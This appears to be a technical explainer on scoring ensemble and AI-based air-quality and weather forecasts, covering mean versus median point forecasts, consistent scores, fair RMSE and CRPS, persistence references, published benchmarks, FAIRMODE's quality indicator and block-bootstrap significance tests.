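Normalised mean bias (NMB), normalised RMSE and the Pearson correlation need one forecast per occasion, but an ensemble supplies several. Suppose five members forecast 10, 12, 14, 18 and 46 micrograms for tomorrow. An analyst could score their mean (20), their median (14) or a single member, such as the unperturbed control forecast. The 75th percentile (18) might suit a health agency that prefers a false alarm to a missed episode. The same ensemble can therefore get quite different scores, depending on which number the analyst chooses.

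Some centres also run a separate model for single forecasts. ECMWF, for example, runs the AI model AIFS Single alongside its ensemble version, AIFS ENS, and upgraded both in May 2026.

### The median of eleven air-quality models

The Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service combines 11 models run by teams in 10 European countries. Its main product, ENSEMBLE, is the median of the models at each grid point (Colette, Collin and colleagues, 2025, *Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service*). The service still used the median in 2026, when Palamarchuk, Sofiev and colleagues evaluated its pollen forecasts in *Advances in pollen forecast quality across CAMS regional models*.

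The service can calculate the median from however many model forecasts arrive on time, and one wildly wrong forecast hardly affects it.

The median gives no protection when most of the models err in the same direction. Palamarchuk and colleagues found that the median was usually unaffected by outliers, but most models forecast far too little alder pollen, so the median was also much too low. Shared errors are likely in this system because all 11 models use the same emissions data and weather forecasts, according to ENEA, the Italian research agency that runs one of them.

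Averaging models reduces RMSE less when their errors are correlated. If the errors of $M$ models have equal variance and a correlation of $c$ with each other, the RMSE of their average is $\sqrt{c+(1-c)/M}$ times that of one model. With 11 models, this factor is 0.30 if the errors are independent and 0.74 if $c$ is 0.5. If $c$ stays at 0.5, adding more models can only reduce the factor to about 0.71.

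Colette and colleagues report that the ENSEMBLE median has the best RMSE overall for ozone and coarse particles, although individual models sometimes beat it, and not always the same one. In the service's after-the-fact reconstruction of 2021, the results are more mixed for days when particle concentrations exceeded 50 micrograms per cubic metre. When the median indicated such a day, it was right more often than any single model, but some single models detected a larger share of the days that occurred.

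Colette and colleagues call the median a "very conservative approach", and the service is developing alternatives. One is already in operation and corrects the median at individual monitoring stations, using a machine-learning method retrained daily on data from the previous three days. A second, experimental alternative replaces the median with a weighted combination of the 11 models, with weights fitted to data from the previous seven days.

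### Consistent scores

Whether to reduce an ensemble to its mean or its median should depend on the score. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that asking for "a forecast" and then applying a familiar error measure can lead to badly wrong conclusions. The forecaster needs to know either the score or which feature of the predictive distribution to report, such as its mean.

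A score is consistent for a feature if issuing that feature gives the best expected score. For a score $S$ where lower is better, and a predictive distribution whose requested feature is $t$, this means

$$E[S(t,O)] \le E[S(F,O)]$$

for every possible forecast $F$, where $E$ is the average over the predictive distribution. The score is strictly consistent if no other forecast does equally well.

Squared error is consistent for the mean. If the predictive distribution has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, then

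$$E[(F-O)^2] = (F-\mu)^2 + \sigma^2.$$

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when $F=\mu$.

Absolute error is consistent for the median. Raising the forecast by a small amount adds that amount to the error if the outcome is below the forecast and subtracts it if the outcome is above. Raising the forecast therefore reduces the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast.

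If the five members are equally likely outcomes, forecasting their mean, 20, gives an expected squared error of 176, compared with 212 for their median, 14. The expected absolute error is 10.4 for the mean and 8.4 for the median.

Other quantiles need an asymmetric score. For the 90th percentile, the score must penalise each microgram of underprediction nine times as heavily as each microgram of overprediction. Some features of a distribution have no strictly consistent score. Gneiting gives the example of conditional value-at-risk, a financial measure whose environmental equivalent would be the average river flow in the worst 5% of outcomes.

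Gneiting shows the effect of a mismatched score with a simulated asset price that is volatile and skewed, as many concentrations are. The price is the square of a normal variable whose variance changes daily. Three forecasters predict it 100,000 times. The "statistician" knows each day's variance and forecasts the true mean, the "optimist" always forecasts 5, and the "pessimist" always forecasts 0.05. The last row of the table gives the score of a forecaster who knows what the statistician knows but issues the best forecast for each score.

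| Forecaster | Squared error | Absolute error | Error divided by observation | Error divided by forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 | 258,000 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 | 1,396,000 | 0.87 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 | 14,000 | 19.24 |
| Best forecast for each score | 5.07 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The statistician scores best only on squared error. The pessimist scores narrowly best on absolute error, although a constant forecast of 0.05 contains no information about any particular day. The median minimises expected absolute error, and the median of this distribution is only 0.455 times its mean, so the statistician's forecasts are much too high for this score. Issuing the median, with the same knowledge, lowers the statistician's absolute error to 0.86.

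Dividing each error by its own observation, as mean normalised bias does, has a more extreme effect. Low observations inflate such scores, so the best-scoring forecast in this example is as close to zero as possible.

Meteorologists usually score point forecasts by squared error. Gneiting counted 109 papers from 2008 in four leading meteorology journals that summarised forecast performance with an average score, and 98 of them used squared error or a transformation of it such as RMSE. The ensemble mean is therefore usually the right point forecast for weather, even if nobody has specified it.

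### Mean and median under the three scores

At a single site, every candidate forecast has the same observed spread in the denominator, so the ensemble mean has the best expected squared error and therefore normally the best normalised RMSE. (Averaging spread-normalised scores across sites can change the target, as the weighted mean described earlier shows.)

Any forecast with the right average has an NMB of zero, even a constant one, so NMB does not favour any particular feature. A nonzero NMB shows that the average is wrong, but a value closer to zero does not mean that one forecast is better than another.

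For correlation, Christensen (2007), in *General Prediction Theory and the Role of R2*, proves that no forecast has a higher squared correlation with the outcome than the conditional mean, which is the average outcome given everything the forecaster knows. Let $m$ be the conditional mean. What remains of the observation after subtracting $m$ is unpredictable, so it has no covariance with any forecast based on the same information. The covariance of $F$ with $O$ therefore equals its covariance with $m$, and

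$$r(F,O) = r(F,m)\,\frac{s_m}{s_O}.$$

The largest possible correlation between forecast and observations is $s_m/s_O$, which a forecast reaches when $r(F,m)$ is 1. Any increasing linear function of the conditional mean does this. Bottai, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *On Optimal Correlation-Based Prediction*, likewise find infinitely many forecasts with the highest correlation. Of these, the one that minimises squared error has the same mean as the observations and the same variance as the conditional mean. These results hold for the population (an unlimited supply of cases). In a finite record, another forecast can have a higher $r$ by chance.

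For a symmetrical ensemble, the mean and median are nearly the same. The choice matters for skewed quantities. Suppose each day's ensemble is large and calibrated, which here means that the observation behaves like one more draw from the same distribution as the members. Suppose too that the distribution is lognormal and the logarithms have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Its mean is then $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ times its median, so issuing the median gives

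$$\mathrm{NMB} = e^{-\sigma^2/2}-1.$$

This is −39% with $\sigma = 1$ and −12% with $\sigma = 0.5$, although nothing is wrong with the ensemble. Here $\sigma$ describes the uncertainty of one day's forecast, not how much concentrations vary over the year.

| Point forecast, $\sigma = 1$ | NMB | Normalised mean absolute error | RMSE relative to that of the mean | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble mean | 0% | 77% | 1.00 | highest possible |
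| Ensemble median | −39% | 68% | 1.04 | the same |

The correlation is the same because the median is 0.61 times the mean on every day. If $\sigma$ varied from day to day, this ratio would too, and the median would generally have a lower correlation. The RMSE rises by only 4%, so an analyst might not notice from RMSE and correlation which reduction the forecaster used, but would see it immediately from the NMB.

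The mean can also look wrong to a user, because in this example it lies at the 69th percentile and the observation is lower than the forecast on 69% of days. A user who wants a forecast with an even chance of being too high or too low needs the median. However, forecasts of the median add up to 39% less than the observed total, so estimating the pollution deposited over a year requires the mean.

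The median's bias also depends on the number of members, even when they are drawn from the same distribution. A single member is its own median and has an expected NMB of zero. With $\sigma = 1$, NMB is about −24% for three members and about −35% for 11.

### How averaging reduces variation

Suppose half of the observed variance at a site is predictable. Each observation is then the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part with equal variance. Each member of a calibrated ensemble has the same predictable part and its own independent draw of the unpredictable part.

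Averaging many members leaves only the predictable part. This ensemble mean has a correlation of $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 0.71, with the observations. Its error is the unpredictable part of the observation, so its RMSE is also 0.71 standard deviations. A single member adds its own unpredictable part, unrelated to the observation's, so its correlation is 0.50 and its RMSE is 1.00 standard deviation.

More generally, if a share $q$ of the variance is predictable, the ensemble mean has a correlation of $\sqrt{q}$ and a normalised RMSE of $\sqrt{1-q}$. A single member has a correlation of $q$ and a normalised RMSE of $\sqrt{2(1-q)}$.

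| Predictable share | r, mean | r, member | RMSE/$s_O$, mean | RMSE/$s_O$, member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1.26 |

When half the variance is predictable, a single member of a perfect ensemble has the same RMSE as a constant forecast of the observed mean, so its normalised RMSE is 1. A reader who takes 1 as the limit of usefulness for this score would dismiss the member, even though it contains information about the day. When only 20% of the variance is predictable, the member has a higher RMSE than the constant forecast.

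In the 50% case, the ensemble mean has only half the observed variance, so it rarely reaches high values. If the data are normally distributed, the observations and any single member each exceed the observed mean by more than two observed standard deviations on about eight days a year, while the ensemble mean does so on about one. Counting the days on which the ensemble mean exceeds a pollution limit would therefore badly underestimate the number of exceedances. The fraction of members above the limit better estimates the chance of exceedance on each day, and adding these fractions over a year gives the expected number of exceedance days.

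Multiplying the ensemble mean's departures from the long-term average by 1.41 would restore the variance but raise the normalised RMSE from 0.71 to 0.77. The stretched forecast would have the right number of high values, but they would still occur where and when the ensemble mean was high, and the forecast would lack the small fluctuations of a real series.

The ratio $s_F/s_O$ helps identify a forecast that behaves like an ensemble mean, because the ratio equals $r$ for a conditional mean and 1 for a member of a calibrated ensemble. Uncertainty cannot explain forecast B's ratio of 0.50, because B's $r$ is 1.

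### Smooth forecasts from AI weather models

Training an AI weather model to minimise squared error has much the same effect as averaging an ensemble. When several outcomes are possible, the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is their mean, even if the mean resembles none of them. If a storm could be in either of two places, the model forecasts a weak, broad storm that covers both.

*Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues, 2023) describes this in models trained for forecasts several days ahead. The paper introduced NeuralGCM, which combines equations for the large-scale atmosphere with a neural network for processes such as cloud formation. For a period in August 2020 that included Hurricane Laura, the AI models' single forecasts of humidity were visibly blurrier than those of ECMWF's physics-based model. NeuralGCM's forecasts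 were less blurry than those of GraphCast and Pangu, two purely neural models. GraphCast's forecasts became blurrier at longer lead times, as one would expect if the model were averaging over a growing range of outcomes.

At long lead times, the ensemble means were smooth, while individual members from both ECMWF and NeuralGCM remained sharp. Beyond about seven days, the means had considerably lower RMSE than the single forecasts. Over the first one to three days, when there is less uncertainty, single forecasts that followed the weather patterns accurately had the lowest RMSE.

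This complicates comparisons between AI and physics-based models. If two centres have the same knowledge, but one issues a realistic scenario and the other issues the mean, the second can have a 29% lower RMSE in the 50% case above. It would be fairer to compare one ensemble mean with another, or at least to report how much each forecast varies.

Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, also note that models trained to make single forecasts tend to smooth out extremes. They tested whether such models could still produce good ensembles. They ran 50 forecasts with each of three models, FuXi, GraphCast and SFNO, using four methods of slightly altering the initial conditions. The ensembles came closer to those designed to be probabilistic, including ECMWF's physics-based ensemble and AIFS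 ENS, but did not match them. The choice of model affected the results more than the choice of method did. This fits the explanation that much of the smoothing comes from training, although the models also differ in other ways.

Developers can change what they reward in training. The squared error used to train NeuralGCM's single forecasts leaves out progressively larger features as lead time increases, so that realistic details aren't penalised for being in the wrong place. A separate term rewards the right amount of variation at each scale. The ensemble version uses a probabilistic score instead of squared error.

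### The number of members

An average of a few members still contains some of their unpredictable variation. If the unpredictable part has variance $\sigma^2$, the mean of $M$ independent members differs from the true conditional mean by a random amount with variance $\sigma^2/M$. The observation differs from the conditional mean by its own unpredictable part, so

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{M} = \sigma^2\left(1+\frac{1}{M}\right).$$

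The mean of a calibrated ensemble of $M$ members therefore has an RMSE $\sqrt{1+1/M}$ times what it would be with an unlimited number of members, and its correlation is lower. The table gives both effects when half the variance is predictable.

| Members | RMSE inflation | RMSE/$s_O$ | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 22% | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 10% | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.74 | 0.67 |
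| 50 | 1% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.71 | 0.71 |

A 10-member ensemble scores nearly 4% worse in RMSE than a 50-member one, even if both models are equally good. Differences between leading systems can be smaller than that.

The "fair" RMSE removes this effect by subtracting an estimate of the extra error. If $F_{i,m}$ is the forecast of member $m$ on occasion $i$ and $F_i$ is the ensemble mean, the variance of the members is

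$$v_i = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(F_{i,m}-F_i)^2,$$

and the fair RMSE is

$$\mathrm{RMSE}_{\mathrm{fair}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[(F_i-O_i)^2-\frac{v_i}{M}\right]}.$$

The five members in the opening example have a mean of 20 and a variance of 220, so the correction is 220/5 = 44. If the observation is 30, the correction reduces the squared error from 100 to 56. If the observation is 20, it reduces the squared error from 0 to −44. A negative value on one occasion is acceptable because the correction only has to be right on average, but the analyst must average over occasions before taking the square root.

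The fair correction uses the members' actual variance and requires only that they are independent draws from one distribution, whereas the factor $\sqrt{1+1/M}$ requires a calibrated ensemble. The 11 Copernicus models do not meet the fair correction's condition because each has its own systematic errors. The service also uses their median instead of their mean.

Papers from 2026 differ in whether they correct the RMSE of the ensemble mean for ensemble size. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* reports fair versions of its scores, including this RMSE, so that systems with different numbers of members are comparable. Kossaifi, Kovachki and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Data-Driven Probabilistic Medium-Range Weather Forecasting*, report the uncorrected RMSE with 56 members and acknowledge its small bias. They also used 56 members for GenCast, the AI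 system they compare theirs with. For a calibrated ensemble, using 56 members instead of the more usual 50 lowers the RMSE by only 0.1%.

A developer who tests a new model with a small ensemble to save computing time should use the fair score, because it estimates how the full system would perform. A user who will receive the average of 10 members should use the uncorrected score, because the forecasts they receive will contain the extra error.

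### Order of operations

Many users need a quantity derived from the forecasts, such as a daily maximum. The analyst can calculate it for each member and then average the results, or average the members first and then calculate it. The two methods can give considerably different values. Suppose two members forecast the following ozone concentrations.

| | 14:00 | 15:00 | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
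| Member 1 | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Member 2 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Mean of the members | 80 | 80 | 80 |

Suppose two ensemble members both forecast a daily maximum of 100 but at different hours, and the highest of their hourly means is 80. If the observed maximum is 100, averaging the members' maxima gives no error, while taking the maximum of the hourly means gives an NMB of −20%. For a forecast of the daily maximum, the analyst should calculate each member's maximum before averaging.

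The daily maximum of an hourly median such as ENSEMBLE can be lower than the median of the individual models' daily maxima, but it cannot be higher. The same is true of means.

For daily averages, it makes no difference whether the analyst combines the members before or after averaging over time if they are combined with a mean, but the order can change the result with a median. Suppose three models each forecast that a smoke plume will pass a site in a different hour of a three-hour period, with a concentration of 90 in that hour and 0 in the other two. Each model's average over the three hours is 30, so the median of the averages is also 30. But the median in each hour is 0, so taking the medians first removes the plume from the combined forecast. For similar reasons, the median concentrations of sulphate, nitrate and the other components of fine particles need not add up to the median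 of the total.

As another example, if one member forecasts a wind of 10 metres per second from the west and another forecasts the same speed from the east, the mean of the speeds is 10 metres per second. Averaging the wind components first gives a speed of zero, which neither member forecast.

Averaging the logarithms of the members and converting back gives the geometric mean, which for a large lognormal ensemble equals the median. For the ensemble described earlier, this gives the same NMB as the median, −39%.

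The score of the average forecast differs from the average of the members' scores. In the 50% case, a large ensemble's mean has a correlation of 0.71, but its members' correlations average 0.50. Both are valid results, so a paper that reports "the ensemble's correlation" should specify which one it used.

### The continuous ranked probability score

Even a well-chosen single number omits the forecast's uncertainty. Suppose one ensemble forecasts 19, 20 and 21 micrograms and another forecasts 5, 5 and 50. Both have a mean of 20, so their NMB, RMSE and correlation would be identical. But the second ensemble indicates a one-in-three chance of an episode, while the first indicates none.

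The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the whole set of members with the observation. Its fair version for one occasion is

$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}|F_m-O| \;-\; \frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}|F_m-F_j|.$$

The first term is the average absolute error of the members. The second is half the average difference between two members, and gives credit for spread. Lower scores are better. (Kossaifi and colleagues print their evaluation formula without the 2 in the second divisor. If the sum counts each pair twice, as theirs appears to, a calibrated ensemble would then have an expected score of zero. Their training formula includes the factor of one half.)

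The two ensembles score as follows for three possible observations.

| Observed | CRPS of 19, 20, 21 | CRPS of 5, 5, 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 14.3 | 0 |
| 20 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 50 | 29.3 | 15.0 |

If the true probabilities are two in three for 5 and one in three for 50, the expected CRPS is 19.3 for the narrow ensemble and 5.0 for the wide one. Over many such days, both ensemble means would have an RMSE of 21.2. CRPS is a proper score, so forecasters get the best expected score by issuing the distribution they believe. It has the same units as the quantity, so comparing sites raises the same normalisation questions as it does with RMSE.

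The spread–skill ratio is a simpler companion to the RMSE of the ensemble mean. It is the typical standard deviation of the members divided by that RMSE, multiplied by $\sqrt{(M+1)/M}$ to allow for the ensemble size $M$. A calibrated ensemble has a ratio of about 1, and a lower ratio suggests that the members are too similar. Kochkov and colleagues describe a ratio of 1 as necessary for calibration. A ratio of 1 is not evidence of skill, because an ensemble drawn at random from the climatology every day also has that ratio.

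CRPS is calculated separately for each place and time. Kossaifi and colleagues warn that an ensemble can be accurate at every point and still have members with unrealistic spatial patterns. For a water company adding up inflow from several rivers, it matters whether the members have high flows in all the rivers at once or in only one at a time. The energy score, which *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* also reports, extends CRPS to several quantities or places together.

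## Reference forecasts and benchmark values

A good score is evidence of a useful forecast only if a simple reference forecast would have scored worse. The usual references are climatology, either constant or seasonal (the average for the time of year), and persistence, which repeats the last observation.

### Good scores without a model

Suppose a site's daily concentrations follow a normal distribution whose mean and standard deviation never change, and consecutive days have a correlation of $\rho$. Persistence sets each forecast equal to the previous day's observation, $F_i = O_{i-1}$. Almost every observation then appears in both totals, once as a forecast and once as an observation, so all but two of them cancel in the numerator of normalised mean bias (NMB):

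$$\mathrm{NMB} = \frac{O_0 - O_n}{\sum_{i=1}^{n} O_i}.$$

In a year with a mean of 15 micrograms, a difference of 30 between those two observations gives an NMB of only 0.5%.

The forecasts are simply the observations moved by one day. They have the same mean and standard deviation as the observations, and their Pearson correlation with them is $\rho$. Only the correlation part of the mean squared error remains, so

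$$\mathrm{RMSE} = s_O\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8, persistence has an NMB near 0, an $r$ of 0.80 and an RMSE of 0.63 standard deviations, or 0.47 IQR for normal data. All three scores look respectable, although the method uses no weather forecast, emissions data or model.

Persistence gets worse at longer lead times. The table is based on the assumption that the correlation falls to 0.8² after two days, 0.8³ after three, and so on.

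| Lead time | r | RMSE/$s_O$, persistence | RMSE/$s_O$, damped persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 2 days | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| 3 days | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 4 days | 0.41 | 1.09 | 0.91 |
| 7 days | 0.21 | 1.26 | 0.98 |

Persistence has a lower RMSE than constant climatology while the correlation is above 0.5, which here means at lead times of up to three days. Damped persistence multiplies the last observation's departure from the mean by the correlation for that lead time. It has the same $r$ as ordinary persistence but is never worse than constant climatology, so it is a stricter reference.

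On days 2 to 8 of the invented series, persistence has an RMSE of 13.0 and an $r$ of 0.78. Forecast D, which is exact except on the day of the episode, has an RMSE of 13.6 and an $r$ of 0.52 on the same days. Both miss the episode, but persistence predicts 16 for that day and D predicts 14. Persistence does worse only on NMB (−40% against −31%), because the series is short and ends on its highest value.

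### Choosing a reference

The same forecast can look good or useless depending on the reference. Take the temperature site described earlier, with an annual wave of 10 °C either side of the mean and day-to-day variation with a variance of 12.5. If the day-to-day variation has a correlation of 0.8 between consecutive days, a one-day forecast with an RMSE of 3 °C gets these skill scores:

| Reference | RMSE of the reference (°C) | r of the reference | Skill score of the forecast |
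|---|---|---|---|
| Constant climatology | 7.9 | undefined | 0.62 |
| Seasonal climatology | 3.5 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Persistence | 2.2 | 0.96 | −0.34 |

Reporting only the first skill score would be very misleading, just as a high Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency can be at a seasonal site.

The most informative reference is usually the best forecast the user could otherwise have had. For forecasts one day ahead, this is often persistence, and for forecasts a week ahead, it is often seasonal climatology. If an operational model already exists, a new system should also beat it.

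The reference must use only information available when the forecast was issued. If a centre issues tomorrow's forecast at noon, persistence cannot use today's 24-hour average. A climatology should come from earlier years. Persistence also needs a recent measurement at the site, so a town without a monitor cannot use it.

### Benchmarks built from published results

Air-quality modellers often compare their scores with published benchmarks instead of a reference forecast. The best-known American set, published in a journal article in 2017, is based on values of NMB, normalised mean absolute error (NMAE) and $r$ from 38 articles published between 2005 and 2015. For each score, the set has a "goal", based on the value that about a third of the results had reached, and a less strict "criterion", based on the value that about two thirds had reached.

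Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations on benchmarks for numerical air quality model applications in China*, applied this method to 307 articles. The table gives the benchmarks for fine particles (PM2.5).

| | NMB | NMAE | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, both countries | within 10% | 35% | 0.70 |
| Criterion, China | within 20% | 45% | 0.60 |
| Criterion, United States | within 30% | 50% | 0.40 |

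The Chinese values of $r$ are for hourly and daily data. For monthly averages, which are easier to match, the goal is 0.90 and the criterion is 0.70.

These benchmarks reflect common practice. About a third of the published results must miss each criterion, however good or bad the models are. If every model improved equally, an updated criterion would be stricter and about a third of results would still miss it.

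Benchmarks for other pollutants also depend on what published models typically achieve. *Recommendations on benchmarks for photochemical air quality model applications in China* (Zhai, Huang and colleagues, 2024) sets the criterion for $r$ at 0.50 for nitrogen dioxide but 0.35 for sulphur dioxide. The sulphur dioxide criterion is lower because weak correlations are more common in the literature for that pollutant, not because they are more useful. At an $r$ of 0.35, an unbiased simulation with the same variance as the observations has a larger mean squared error than a constant forecast of the observed mean.

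Benchmark values based on percentiles of published scores also reflect errors that many models share. In the articles that Zhai and colleagues reviewed, the median NMB for carbon monoxide was −33%, possibly because emission inventories were too low. When most models have the same fault, a new model with that fault can still meet the benchmark.

The literature is also an uneven sample. About 30% of the American data points came from a single article, and another 30% came from 19 articles that used the CMAQ model for summers in the eastern United States. Researchers may also be more likely to publish simulations that performed well. Among articles on China, Huang and colleagues found two that gave the formula for RMSE as the formula for the "correlation coefficient".

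It is harder to meet the benchmarks for all three scores than for one. The American review found 35 PM2.5 cases that reported all three scores. Of these, 14 met all three criteria and only one met all three goals.

These limits come from the 2017 article and are not binding, though some writers attribute them to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For example, *A new set of indicators for model evaluation complementing FAIRMODE's modelling quality* (de Meij, Cuvelier and colleagues, 2025) describes an NMB within 15% for ozone and 30% for PM2.5 as EPA criteria. EPA suggested acceptable ranges for ozone scores in its 1991 guidance, but not as a strict test. In its 2007 guidance and a 2014 draft, it recommended no numerical limits and asked modellers to weigh several kinds of evidence.

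### Persistence against the benchmarks

At the site with a one-day correlation of 0.8, persistence easily meets the PM2.5 goals for NMB and $r$. Its NMAE depends on the ratio of the standard deviation to the mean. The RMSE of persistence at this site is 0.63 times the standard deviation, and for normal data the average absolute error is 0.80 times the RMSE. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the NMAE is therefore 0.80 × 0.63 × 0.5, or 25%, and persistence meets all three goals. Only one of the 35 American cases met all three.

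Older measurements also do well.

| Age of the measurement | NMB | NMAE | r | Strictest full set met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | about 0% | 25% | 0.80 | goals |
| 2 days | about 0% | 34% | 0.64 | Chinese criteria |
| 4 days | about 0% | 43% | 0.41 | American criteria |

The four-day-old measurement, used as a forecast, meets every American criterion, although its RMSE is 9% larger than that of a constant forecast of the mean. Meeting the criteria therefore does not show that a forecast is better than a constant forecast.

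Defenders of benchmarks say that they provide context and were never meant to prove skill. The modellers who proposed the American set said that a poor score should prompt further investigation, and that the set should not serve as a rigid pass/fail test. Huang and colleagues likewise wanted Chinese modellers to be able to compare their results with earlier work. A modeller whose simulation has an $r$ of 0.3 for PM2.5 can see from the benchmarks that most other simulations do better, and may then look for an error in the emissions data.

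Comparing these models with persistence can also be unfair. Many of them calculate concentrations from emissions and weather without using the previous day's measurements, which makes an $r$ of 0.7 more impressive. They can also estimate how concentrations would change if a city halved its traffic emissions, which persistence cannot do.

This is a good reason to use benchmarks for checking simulations, but a weak reason to use them to show that a daily forecast is useful. Persistence is a direct alternative to a daily forecast, and anyone with the observations needed to score the forecast can usually score persistence too.

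### Dividing by measurement uncertainty

European modellers have taken a different approach, which does not depend on how well other models perform. *Performance criteria to evaluate air quality modeling applications* (2012) proposed allowing models a margin of error similar to that of the measurements. FAIRMODE turned this idea into its modelling quality indicator (MQI):

$$\mathrm{MQI} = \frac{\mathrm{RMSE}}{2\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}U_i^2}},$$

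where $U_i$ is the uncertainty of the measurement on occasion $i$. The factor of 2 makes sense if the measurement and the model may each be off by $U$, because they can then differ by $2U$ while both remain within their margins. A model meets the objective if the MQI is 1 or less at no fewer than 90% of stations. For annual averages, the indicator divides the absolute bias by twice the uncertainty of the annual mean.

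The MQI divides the RMSE by twice the typical measurement uncertainty, so forecasts need not be more accurate than the instruments, and the limit has a physical meaning. But a forecast can pass without being useful, and less certain measurements make the test easier to pass. If the typical uncertainty is 5 micrograms, the limit on the RMSE is 10. At a site where the observations have a standard deviation of 9, a constant forecast of their mean would have an MQI of 0.9 and pass.

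De Meij and colleagues applied these tests to the Copernicus service's European air-quality models and their median. They compared reconstructions of 2021 with measurements that the models had not used. Their analysis covered Spain, France, Germany, Poland and Italy, and every model met the annual and daily objectives for PM2.5.

The models nevertheless underestimated PM2.5 in Poland by up to 13 micrograms in winter, but by no more than 3 in summer. The average daily MQI there was 1.23 in winter and 0.60 in summer, so the full-year score did not show that the models failed in winter. Three models also failed a separate test of the difference between winter and summer. De Meij and colleagues suggest that the emission inventories may omit vapours that condense into particles, an omission that would matter most in the heating season.

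Researchers have questioned whether the PM2.5 limits are strict enough, partly because the test assumes a larger measurement uncertainty for PM2.5 than for coarser particles. The same framework did show a weakness in the models for nitrogen dioxide. Annual modelling quality indicators (MQIs) were generally above 1.5 but much lower without the traffic stations, because the models' grid cells, roughly 10 kilometres wide, are too coarse to represent roadside pollution.

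### Testing whether one forecast beats another

A forecast may have a lower RMSE than its reference only by chance. To test this, the analyst should score both forecasts on the same cases and examine the differences between their errors, which removes much of the variation that the errors share.

Suppose two systems have mean squared errors of 100 and 90 over a year. Each system's daily squared errors have a standard deviation of 150, and the two systems' squared errors have a correlation of 0.9. The daily differences then have a standard deviation of $150\sqrt{2(1-0.9)} = 67$, which gives a paired 95% interval of 10 ± 7 for the improvement. If the analyst wrongly treats the squared errors as uncorrelated, the interval is 10 ± 22.

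That calculation still assumes the days are independent. If the correlation between the differences is 0.5 for consecutive days and falls geometrically at longer lags, the year contains about as much information as 122 independent days. The interval widens to 10 ± 12, which includes zero, so the apparent improvement could be due to chance.

Block resampling, or the block bootstrap, allows for this dependence without a formula. The analyst draws blocks of consecutive dates at random, with replacement, until the new series is as long as the original. Each block keeps both forecasts and all the sites for its dates, because neighbouring sites share the same weather. The analyst then recalculates the difference in RMSE and repeats the procedure thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results forms the interval. Blocks that are too short split up spells of persistent weather, while very long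 ones leave too few blocks to draw from.

Kheder, Boy and Liu (2026) use this method in *Global probabilistic forecasting of air pollution at the kilometre scale*, which introduces Foehn, an AI system for PM2.5. They resampled forecast start dates 10,000 times in seven-day blocks. They compared systems on identical station-days, using rival forecasts issued at the same time as Foehn's.

In one test, a component that calculates where the arriving air came from reduced the continuous ranked probability score by about 6% one day ahead and about 3% three days ahead. The reduction was not significant at longer lead times. These tests all used forecasts for 2022, so the intervals do not measure how much the results would differ in another year.

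Analysts can also resample areas instead of dates, but the intervals then reflect variation between areas rather than between dates. Rouzegari, Afzali Gorooh and colleagues (2026), in *West-WRF AI 2-km*, divided a map of precipitation forecasts over the western United States into blocks of 33 by 33 grid cells, about 132 kilometres across, and used the same 1,000 resamples of these blocks for every system. They had found that resampling storms gave unstable and very wide intervals because there were few independent storms.

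Those wide intervals may have been informative. Resampling areas always keeps the same three winters, so it shows how much the scores depend on which areas are included, but not whether the ranking would hold in a winter with different storms.

### How recent AI forecasts compare

AI air-quality forecasts now often beat operational models. They are usually compared with the global forecasts of the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS). *AirMPA* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that its system beats CAMS in about 90% of the combinations of pollutant and lead time over five days, and in all of them beyond 48 hours. It also cites an earlier AI model, Aurora, as beating conventional models on 74% of measures.

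A count of wins does not show how large the improvements are, since a system could win 90% of the comparisons by 1% each. The comparisons are also related, because a system that forecasts a pollutant well at 48 hours will probably do so at 60 hours too.

*BiXiao* (Ji, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system for the region around Beijing with CAMS. For PM2.5 six hours ahead, the AI system had an $r$ of 0.87 and an RMSE of 21 µg/m³, compared with 0.60 and 41 µg/m³ for CAMS. At 72 hours, the correlations were 0.44 for the AI system and 0.45 for CAMS.

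BiXiao starts from the latest measurements at the monitoring stations used to score it. A persistence forecast would have the same advantage, so beating CAMS at six hours does not show how much BiXiao adds to those measurements. Its advantage over CAMS in correlation disappeared by 72 hours, which is consistent with that advantage coming largely from the starting values. However, its RMSE for PM2.5 was lower than that of CAMS at every lead time.

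Foehn's evaluation compares its forecasts with those of CAMS and Aurora at 6,324 stations in six monitoring networks. One day ahead, Foehn's RMSE was 12.7 micrograms, 17% lower than that of CAMS (15.2) and 19% lower than that of Aurora (15.7). The forecasts were retrospective, because Foehn starts from detailed pollution maps that are not yet available in real time.

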